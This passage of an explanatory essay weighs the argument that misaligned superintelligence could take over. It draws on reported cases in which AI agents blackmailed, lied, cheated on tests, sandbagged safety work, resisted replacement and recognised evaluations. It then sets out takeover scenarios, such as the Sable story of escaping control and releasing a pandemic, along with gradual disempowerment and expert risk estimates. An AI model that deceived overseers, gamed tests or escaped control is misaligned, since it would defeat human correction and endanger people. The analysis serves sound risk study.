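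Score-seeking does not explain all of this behaviour. Some of the agents in July gave up their own chances so that they could help others, and the Claude judges had no score to gain by mislabelling transcripts.

Imitation of people explains these cases better. People are often loyal to colleagues and lie for a good cause, and the blackmail scenario resembles the plot of a thriller. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that Anthropic blamed the blackmail on training texts in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself. The persona selection model and the work on emergent misalignment also fit this explanation. The imitation explanation predicts that behaviour will depend on the sort of character a situation calls for, and that different training examples will change it, as the examples of ethical advice did. A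 more capable system would then play the same characters more skilfully. That would be good if developers could reliably choose the character, but a very capable system playing a villain could be as dangerous as any machine that is not human-like.

If the systems had alien final goals, their misconduct should promote the same strange outcome across unrelated tasks, even when no instruction, score or story pointed towards it. None of these cases shows that pattern. The models in the blackmail experiment behaved properly once the researchers removed the threat and the conflict, and the agents in July were trying to pass a test that someone had set them.

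This explanation also predicts that a more capable system would behave well until it expected to win, so good behaviour alone cannot refute it. But many of these models wrote out their plans to cheat or blackmail in plain language, and they would probably have shown some sign of a stranger aim too. This argument will weaken if later models reveal less. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety tasks, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly.

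Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* suggests that AI systems may also fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. More capable systems of this kind would cause something like industrial accidents. The Hugging Face attack was too well organised to fit that description, though the agents also spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

### From current systems to a superintelligence

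These results support a modest form of the third premise. Developers using present methods often get behaviour they did not intend, and a model that understands a rule may still break it. The results also give some support to the fourth premise, since agents given ordinary tasks sometimes lied, gained access or resisted replacement because doing so helped with the task. Several things make it hard to infer from current systems how far a superintelligence would go.

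None of these agents had a realistic chance of taking control from humanity. Tarsney's work suggests that near-absolute power might tempt an agent that had no reason to pursue smaller amounts, so current agents may show restraint only because little power is available to them. The risk could also be smaller than current cheating suggests, because an agent that cheats when its task is impossible might have no use for power over the world, and a far more capable one would find fewer tasks impossible.

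The tests also become less useful as models learn to recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an internal analysis in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The company accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

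Developers also train later models to avoid the failures they have already found, so a model may do well on a well-known test mainly because it was trained on similar cases. Researchers who search for failures bias the results the other way, because they publish the scenarios in which models did worst. Neither a blackmail rate of 96 per cent nor one of zero therefore shows how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, let alone how a superintelligence would behave.

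Lower rates of cheating would not necessarily mean less danger either. UK AISI warns that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if it became no more frequent, because they could find methods that work better and are harder to detect. The most informative test would make a system believe it had a real chance to seize power. Researchers can only simulate that chance, and the more capable the system is, the harder it will be to fool.

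## How humanity could be destroyed or sidelined

The argument's fifth premise is that if a misaligned superintelligence had a real chance to take control from people and acted on it, the result would be human extinction or disempowerment. Whether the machine would win is one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to an article in Lawfare. What it would do with people after winning is just as disputed.

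### Where its advantage would come from

Some of the machine's advantages would come from being software. Anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a program, whereas each new surgeon takes years to train. A thousand copies that each thought ten times as fast as a person would do ten thousand years of human thinking in one year. They might also coordinate better than people do, because copies with the same goal have little reason to work against each other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems do not tire, can work anywhere and can pick up new tasks quickly.

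A machine that outperformed every laboratory at research could invent tools and weapons its opponents lacked. It might also be very persuasive. Companies already test different versions of their online content to see which holds people's attention, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses far more efficiently.

But intelligence alone does not guarantee power. More thinking would not make a clinical trial finish sooner, and people own the factories a machine would need to make things. The best chess program would lose to a competent club player if it started with only a king and pawns. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear a country with superintelligence could find all of its enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that the enemy could take countermeasures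 that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Defenders of the argument that a superintelligence could take over reply that people will give it the power it needs beyond its intelligence. Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025) that AI systems already trade shares, drive cars and operate military drones, in some cases only as prototypes, and that they may eventually outnumber people. A superintelligence that ran much of the economy and the army would already have power to build on. Slow manufacturing would delay it, but it could behave well in the meantime. Bales still considers the case for machines this powerful speculative.

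Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed by then. This is almost true by definition, so the dispute is about what AI would need to be capable of this. That depends on the opposition it would face, which might include other AIs.

### One AI against many

A world with many powerful AIs could be safer than a world with one. Bales suggests that people might ally with some systems against others, and use the less advanced AI they still controlled to narrow the gap. Attacking humanity would then be risky even for a very capable machine. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip maximiser might restrain itself because it would have to delegate gathering resources to other AIs, which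 it might not be able to control.

The AIs might instead cooperate against people. Bales imagines a coalition whose members sign a binding contract to seize control and use it to serve every member's goals. If a takeover were easy enough, even AIs with modest goals might join, though he says this requires strong assumptions about their power and their ability to coordinate. Their choice would also depend on whether they could make more reliable deals with each other than with people, and whether people had anything to offer them.

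The Hugging Face attack makes such cooperation easier to imagine, but the agents involved had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle. Superintelligences built by rival companies might have much less in common.

Even AIs that kept each other in check might not protect people. Great powers have often kept each other in check while fighting over smaller countries. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that if several AIs were racing to expand their industry, one that slowed down to protect people might fall behind. Having more rogue AIs would also make it more likely that one of them could gain from killing people on a large scale. Competition among AIs would therefore help people most if some of the strongest AIs had a reason to want humans alive.

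### Dying as a side effect or as a threat

A superintelligence that had taken over could kill everyone without intending to. Greenblatt expects its industry to grow until it boils the oceans or consumes the living world for energy and materials, unless the superintelligence has a reason to hold back. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, in a line Bales quotes: "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else."

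Bales thinks the danger, like that of power-seeking in general, is greatest if the machine's goals are open-ended. If such a machine could take nearly everything, it might leave people too little to live on, even if they posed no threat to it and could do nothing for it.

A machine might also kill people because they could threaten it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the first machine would probably find it easier to get rid of people than to protect everything against whatever they built next.

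Bales doubts that AI would keep fearing people. A weak AI could not overpower them, and a strong enough one would have little to fear from them and no need for their labour. AI would have a reason to control people only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, which may not exist. Soares's argument widens this zone, because a machine that no army could harm might still fear a rival superintelligence. But it could deal with that threat without killing anyone, by keeping people away from advanced computers, as governments already do with certain dangerous technologies.

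Greenblatt thinks a takeover would probably kill more people if the AI were less powerful, because a weaker AI would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing them. The deadliest AI might therefore be one that is only just strong enough to win, though a weaker AI might also have a reason to spare some people, since it could need human allies for a while.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about such a takeover in the second part of their book. A company called Galvanic finishes training a new reasoning model, Sable, and gives it many math problems to solve. Sable secretly works out how to escape the company's control, spreads to other computers, and gathers money and human helpers. Later it causes a pandemic that spreads around the world in several waves. The survivors depend more and more on AI, machines take over their work, and everyone eventually dies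 as Sable's industry expands.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video version departs from the book. It describes several abilities that Sable, the AI in the scenario, has and today's most powerful models lack. For example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of ordinary language. This matters to the plot because many current models have written out their plans to misbehave in words people could read.

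Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story to make the danger easier to picture and to illustrate their claim that many different paths lead to the same end. They say in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, that it is not a prediction, and they recognise that a long chain of plausible steps is unlikely as a whole. If each of twenty independent steps had a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all twenty happening would be only about 12 per cent.

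One story cannot establish a claim about many paths. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which all goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Someone who thinks present methods might produce decent goals will not find easy alignment unrealistic, so the challenge mostly returns readers to the dispute about training.

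The same page sketches other ways the story could begin. In one, AI spreads gradually through the economy, without a sudden breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it appears. Eventually, on an otherwise ordinary day, AIs reach the point where they could cut people out of decisions if they tried to do so together.

### Whether trade would protect people

A superintelligence might get more from people by trading with them than by killing them. War is destructive, and Bales notes that nations often do better by buying what they want than by fighting for it. This gives a machine a good reason to keep the peace as long as people could seriously damage it. If they could not, the case for trade would depend on what people produce.

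Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. This gives economists a reason to think that the weaker party always has something to offer. Yudkowsky explains the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food, but Freedonia works for only 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

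The law shows that Freedonia and Sylvania do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but Freedonia might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. The law also doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn enough to live on. If a machine can do a worker's job for $1 a day, no employer would pay her more than that. If the land and energy needed to keep her alive are worth $20 a day to other machines, she could not afford to eat. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories when cars replaced them because a horse's work was no longer worth the price of its hay.

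Thompson thinks that a superintelligence would still have good reason not to take everything. In his model, it gives human welfare no weight at all and wants the zinc that people own. If it steals all the zinc today, people will have little reason to produce more, so a patient machine will do better to tax them for ever. It taxes them if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is what the machine gains by stealing everything now, s is what it can then get in each later period, and T is what it gets from taxes in each period. The discount factor δ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a more patient machine. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the machine chooses taxes whenever δ is at least two thirds. Thompson calls such a machine a "rational autocrat", and expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

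Competition would also help people in this model. If several superintelligences each ruled a territory and people could move between them, a ruler that took too much would lose its workers to a neighbour. Even against a machine with only one opportunity to steal, people could strike by producing only enough to live on until it paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the machine nor leave, and the machine cares little about the future.

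These results depend on people remaining the best source of zinc. Suppose the machine could clear them off the land and mine it with robots, for a gain of 50 in each later period. Then s is 50 and the condition becomes 50δ ≥ 60, which no amount of patience can satisfy. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would leave mining to people because it would have better uses for its computing power. But it could build simpler machines to do the mining. The model does show that a machine would treat people better while it needed them, which could be valuable during a transition.

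Thompson also warns that designing AI to care only about the near future could be dangerous. Such an AI would have less reason to take control, as the usual arguments about power suggest, but if it did, it would have more reason to take everything at once.

### A sliver of sunlight

If people had nothing to sell, the machine might still spare them because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is enormous. Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output by leaving a gap to let light reach the Earth. This is like asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

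Yudkowsky points out that the billionaire Bernard Arnault will not hand over $77 merely because he can afford it; he has to want to. He could spend the money on billions of other things, and a superintelligence with sunlight to spare would have just as many other uses for it. Some AIs might be content with a little energy, but their developers would see them as failures and build more ambitious ones. If a machine did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because all the human bodies on Earth run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

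The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that a machine might well care a little about people. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* recounts his comparison with humans, who are somewhat nice to animals and use a small part of their resources to help creatures that can do nothing for them in return. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to be kind, or at least to seem kind, so Christiano sees no good reason to be almost certain that they would have no kindness at all. Sparing people would take so few of a machine's resources that very little kindness might be enough.

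Soares replies that a machine could care about weaker creatures in many ways, most of which would not give people what they want. It might grant every wish literally, including the foolish ones, or prefer an improved version of humanity to the existing one. Human affection for dogs has produced the pug, which struggles to breathe. The comparison with animals is also less comforting than it seems, because people are kindest to animals when kindness requires little sacrifice, and they eat billions of them every year.

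Both sides roughly agree on how much a superintelligence would give up by keeping people alive. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would delay its expansion by less than a year, probably less than a month, and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because it cared or because it expected other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward it. After allowing for impatience, mistakes and races between AIs, he puts the chance that a slight reason would exist and be enough at about 70 per cent. One commenter on his essay put the chance that the machine would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

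A machine that was slightly kind to people could still do them great harm. If it wanted only to keep them alive, it could boil the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter. It would also have little reason to avoid killing people during the takeover, when sparing them might lower its chance of winning. Greenblatt therefore expects that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are most useful for showing which considerations matter most. They still seriously challenge the claim that everyone would certainly die.

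### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function, and that AI could remove this need.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Shops sell people coffee because people can pay for it, mostly with money earned by doing work that others need. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideas depend on living followers, so an ideology that destroys its own community usually disappears with it.

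If AI became better and cheaper than people at most work, a company that kept human managers would lose business to companies that did not, and a country that kept its army and civil service human would fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people might be sensible on its own, and each AI might do exactly what its user asked. But over time, workers would lose their income, governments would depend on taxes from AI companies, and an automated police force would have no human officers who could refuse an order.

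Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by automated industry to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to give them less say. This is good evidence that people can lose political influence when a state stops needing their money, but it does not show that they would starve. Oil states still share wealth, at least with the groups whose loyalty they need, though a fully automated state might not need anyone's loyalty.

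Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them. The early stages might also look encouraging. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

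Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people remain rich by today's standards but control a shrinking share of the economy, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more extreme one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

This route does not need the third or fourth premise of the argument about superintelligence. The AI systems could have the goals their developers intended and not seek power, and no single system would have to be superintelligent. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people might hand over control could therefore be right even if no machine would seize it, and it is not evidence that one would.

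In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would not quietly accept a gradual loss of control to AI. He says that gradual scenarios describe the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements, conflict and changes in public opinion. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins it, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the technology arrived. He thinks the future could branch or reverse in ways that we would not foresee by extending present trends.

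Jedlička is right that people rarely accept such large changes without resisting, and Kulveit and colleagues give this resistance too little weight. They argue that those who refuse to replace people will lose out to those who don't, but laws and treaties can sometimes limit this competition. Timing is a harder problem, because people who wait until AI has replaced both the workers and the police will have much less to bargain with. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a mass protest works partly because the police may refuse to break it up. Jedlička notes that even early resistance might lead to major social conflict.

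### When losing power is a catastrophe

Disempowered people can lead very different lives, and Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. People are dominated if someone has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they cannot build a good life, and disenfranchised if humanity has no influence over the course of civilisation. He mostly sets aside how bad each would be, but his distinctions help to answer that question.

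A superintelligence could make all the important decisions while people live long, comfortable lives with good food, close friends and interesting hobbies. These people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether they would also be dominated is less clear. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has a lot of power over the players but uses it for their benefit and with their consent. A kind superintelligence might seem similar, except that people could not leave it the way players can leave a team. On another view Bales discusses, having illegitimate power over someone is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it.

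Such people would also be comfortable only as long as the machine wanted them to be, and they could do nothing if that changed. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is too harsh if their lives are good, but it shows why many people would want a say even if they had no complaints. Still, someone who had lived under a cruel dictator might reasonably prefer the machine.

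In another of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs its own affairs, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that made an attack not worthwhile. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he often thinks of existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. By that measure, losing the rest of the galaxy could be an enormous loss, though it might matter little to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, their children and their grandchildren.

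The hardest case is one in which humans die out but AIs inherit the Earth and create a civilisation full of friendship, curiosity and joy. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes, concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. By that definition, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if the AIs flourished, but it could be one if humans lived on in comfort and were permanently sidelined. People who value humanity for its own sake will find this hard to accept.

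Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not oppose artificial successors in principle. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review by a supporter of building superintelligence, quotes a footnote in which they hope that life from Earth, including superhuman AI, will one day "fill the stars with fun and wonder." They object to rushing because they expect present methods to produce something like the paperclip maximiser, which would spread through space without creating anything of value.

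However good AI successors might be, that would not excuse killing eight billion people to take power. Each of those people would still have lost their life. A peaceful handover that people had freely chosen would be very different. Bales adds that a society in which AIs held most of the power might be just once it existed, if the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, but that this would not make it a good idea to create one. People would have to decide beforehand whether the successors were worth valuing, and they could not reverse the decision if they were wrong.

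## How likely experts think it is, and how the numbers are made

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about how likely AI is to end in disaster. A list compiled by Grey and Segerie gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio's as 20 per cent, LeCun's as below 0.01 per cent and Yudkowsky's as above 95 per cent. Researchers call such an estimate a person's p(doom), and the estimates differ partly because people mean different things by "doom".

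### The event, the period and the condition

Even Hinton's estimate differs between sources. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives the same figure as his estimate of the chance of societal collapse, which most people might survive. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said "nobody knows how to estimate it".

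The period an estimate covers greatly affects how much danger it implies. A risk of 10 per cent in every decade would add up to about 52 per cent over seven decades. So 10 per cent within ten years is a much more pessimistic estimate than 10 per cent by the end of the century, unless nearly all the danger comes early.

Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that humanity will go extinct if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they think people can still decide not to build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from doing so. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares but gave such a treaty an even chance of working would put the overall risk at no more than about 50 per cent.

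Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. His claim covers only about four years, so one could agree with him and still share Hinton's worry about the decades after 2030.

The table adds estimates from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there.

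| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | none | about 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | none | more than 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | "it turns out catastrophic" | not stated | none stated | 20% |
| Amodei | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | not stated | none stated | 10–25% |
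| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | everyone dies | not stated | superintelligence built with methods like today's | near certainty |
| LeCun | "doom" | not stated | none stated | below 0.01% |
| Huang, 2026 | end of the world | by 2030 | none | 0% |

Only Hinton and Hubinger are clearly answering the same question, and they roughly agree.

### What the surveys found

Surveys remove some of this confusion by asking many people the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of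 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. At least half answered 5 per cent or less, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean.

Grace and colleagues also worded the question in other ways and found that, depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon", but papers from 2026 still use the 2023 figures.

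The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered nearly the same question and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, so they were not a random sample. Their answers may also have differed because the organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, and because AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

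More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. It covered AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of everyone alive died within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

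| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some doubted that the death toll would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because they thought smaller disasters would make governments act first. The experts' median estimate was a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

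These figures are not directly comparable with a p(doom), because a catastrophe on that scale need not be an existential one.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also brought together people who disagreed about the same event. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants, all specialists in the subject, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Wording cannot fully explain the difference, which is a factor of about 170. It is hard to know which group to trust more. Specialists know more about AI, but some chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly quickly and were mostly about more familiar kinds of event.

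Knowledge of the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. But the survey doesn't show that learning more makes estimates more accurate, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they cannot.

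In March 2026, users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points of it. Growiec and Prettner pass on a warning that these forecasts are probably too optimistic, because if everyone dies, nobody will be left to care about the scores of users who predicted survival.

### Multiplying premises

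Some researchers split the question into parts so that others can see how they reached their estimates. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
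| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This goes so far that it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was therefore about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Modest adjustments can produce a change of that size, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five numbers raises the overall estimate to 12 per cent. Few people could say confidently whether the probability of the third premise should be 40 or 50 per cent.

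A common complaint is that long chains of premises make the risk look too small. If someone gives each of six premises an 80 per cent chance, the product is 26 per cent. If they split every premise in two and give each part 80 per cent, the product falls to 7 per cent, although they have learned nothing new about AI.

The multiplication is valid only if each number assumes the earlier premises are true. Someone who supposes that AI agents are already seeking power and doing enormous damage should perhaps be much more confident that they will go further. People can easily forget this and give the number that seemed right before making that assumption. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

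A chain of probabilities also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's 5 per cent, for example, leaves out a gradual loss of control to AI systems that never seek power, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously would put the total risk higher.

Growiec and Prettner use a formula with two routes:

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>.

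Here p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p<sub>2</sub> is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. The chance that its goals are misaligned from the start is p<sub>3</sub>. If they are not, p<sub>4</sub> is the chance that they go wrong later and the AI fails to correct them. Growiec and Prettner made up several sets of inputs to match well-known estimates. Three of them give fairly similar results:

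| View | p<sub>1</sub> | p<sub>2</sub> | p<sub>3</sub> | p<sub>4</sub> | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| The AI will arrive, but people will probably stay in charge | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The AI will arrive and probably take over, but it will probably be benign | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 20 per cent may agree about very little. People with these views would react differently to the same news. If it became certain that such AI was coming, the first person's estimate should double to about 38 per cent, while the other two should not change theirs.

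### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, lists their four main answers:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
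- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

On this account, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the risk is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. For the risk to be as low as 0.01 per cent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, each would need a 90 per cent chance of success, or at least one would have to be almost certain to succeed.

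Doubt about the survival stories raises the estimate of risk instead of lowering it. A cautious person who gives every uncertain claim about the future a 20 per cent chance would put the risk at less than 0.01 per cent using Carlsmith's six premises, but at 41 per cent using the four survival stories.

The weakness of this method is that its list of stories may be incomplete. Rival AIs might hold each other in check, or a superintelligence might leave people alone because it could pursue its goals better elsewhere. Svarc mentions that Cappelen and his co-authors briefly consider a case in which AI seizes the Earth but humanity escapes. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve whatever risk remained after the first four.

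Cappelen and his co-authors also ask a broader question than Carlsmith does. They consider the next few thousand years, and they count a drastic fall in population or the loss of meaningful choices as destruction. A technical barrier could much more plausibly last until 2070 than for millennia, so the same person could reasonably answer Carlsmith's question with 5 per cent and theirs with a far higher figure.

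Svarc thinks they are too pessimistic about alignment. They argue that AI systems will serve some people at the expense of others and so come into serious conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states do this too, but that this alone would give us little reason to expect a very powerful state to destroy humanity. If this reply persuaded someone to raise the chance of alignment from 10 to 50 per cent and leave the other three chances at 10, their estimate would fall from 66 to 36 per cent. But Svarc's objection is that the case for a low chance of alignment is incomplete, which doesn't show that 50 per cent is right.

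Anyone estimating their p(doom) would benefit from using both methods for the same event and period. If one gives 5 per cent and the other 60 per cent, at least some of the inputs do not reflect what that person believes.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Huang rejects such estimates altogether. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that Hinton's 10 per cent was "not grounded on science", and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner reports that Huang also thinks such predictions do harm, for instance by putting young people off college. Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies depend on, was worth $5.3 trillion at the time. Huang says the company's success depends on customers using its products safely. His financial interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

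He is right that nobody has measured this risk. An insurer can use records of millions of past journeys to estimate how often cars crash, but there are no such records for superintelligent machines. Hinton agrees, and told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

The same objection applies to Huang's figure of zero, which implies more certainty than 10 per cent does. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), Hinton replied that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.

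Hinton has also said that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison helps explain why a 10 per cent risk would be alarming, but it is not evidence that the risk is 10 per cent. It also leaves out what people would lose by staying off the bus. Someone waiting for AI to find a cure for their illness might accept a risk that a healthy person would not.

The best reply to Huang is that governments have to make decisions before anybody can measure the risk. A government that does nothing is acting as if the danger were small enough to ignore, even if it has never put a number on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that likelihood must be kept separate from severity, because an unlikely event can be just as worrying if it is bad enough. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent to 800,000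 deaths on average, and a 10 per cent chance to 800 million.

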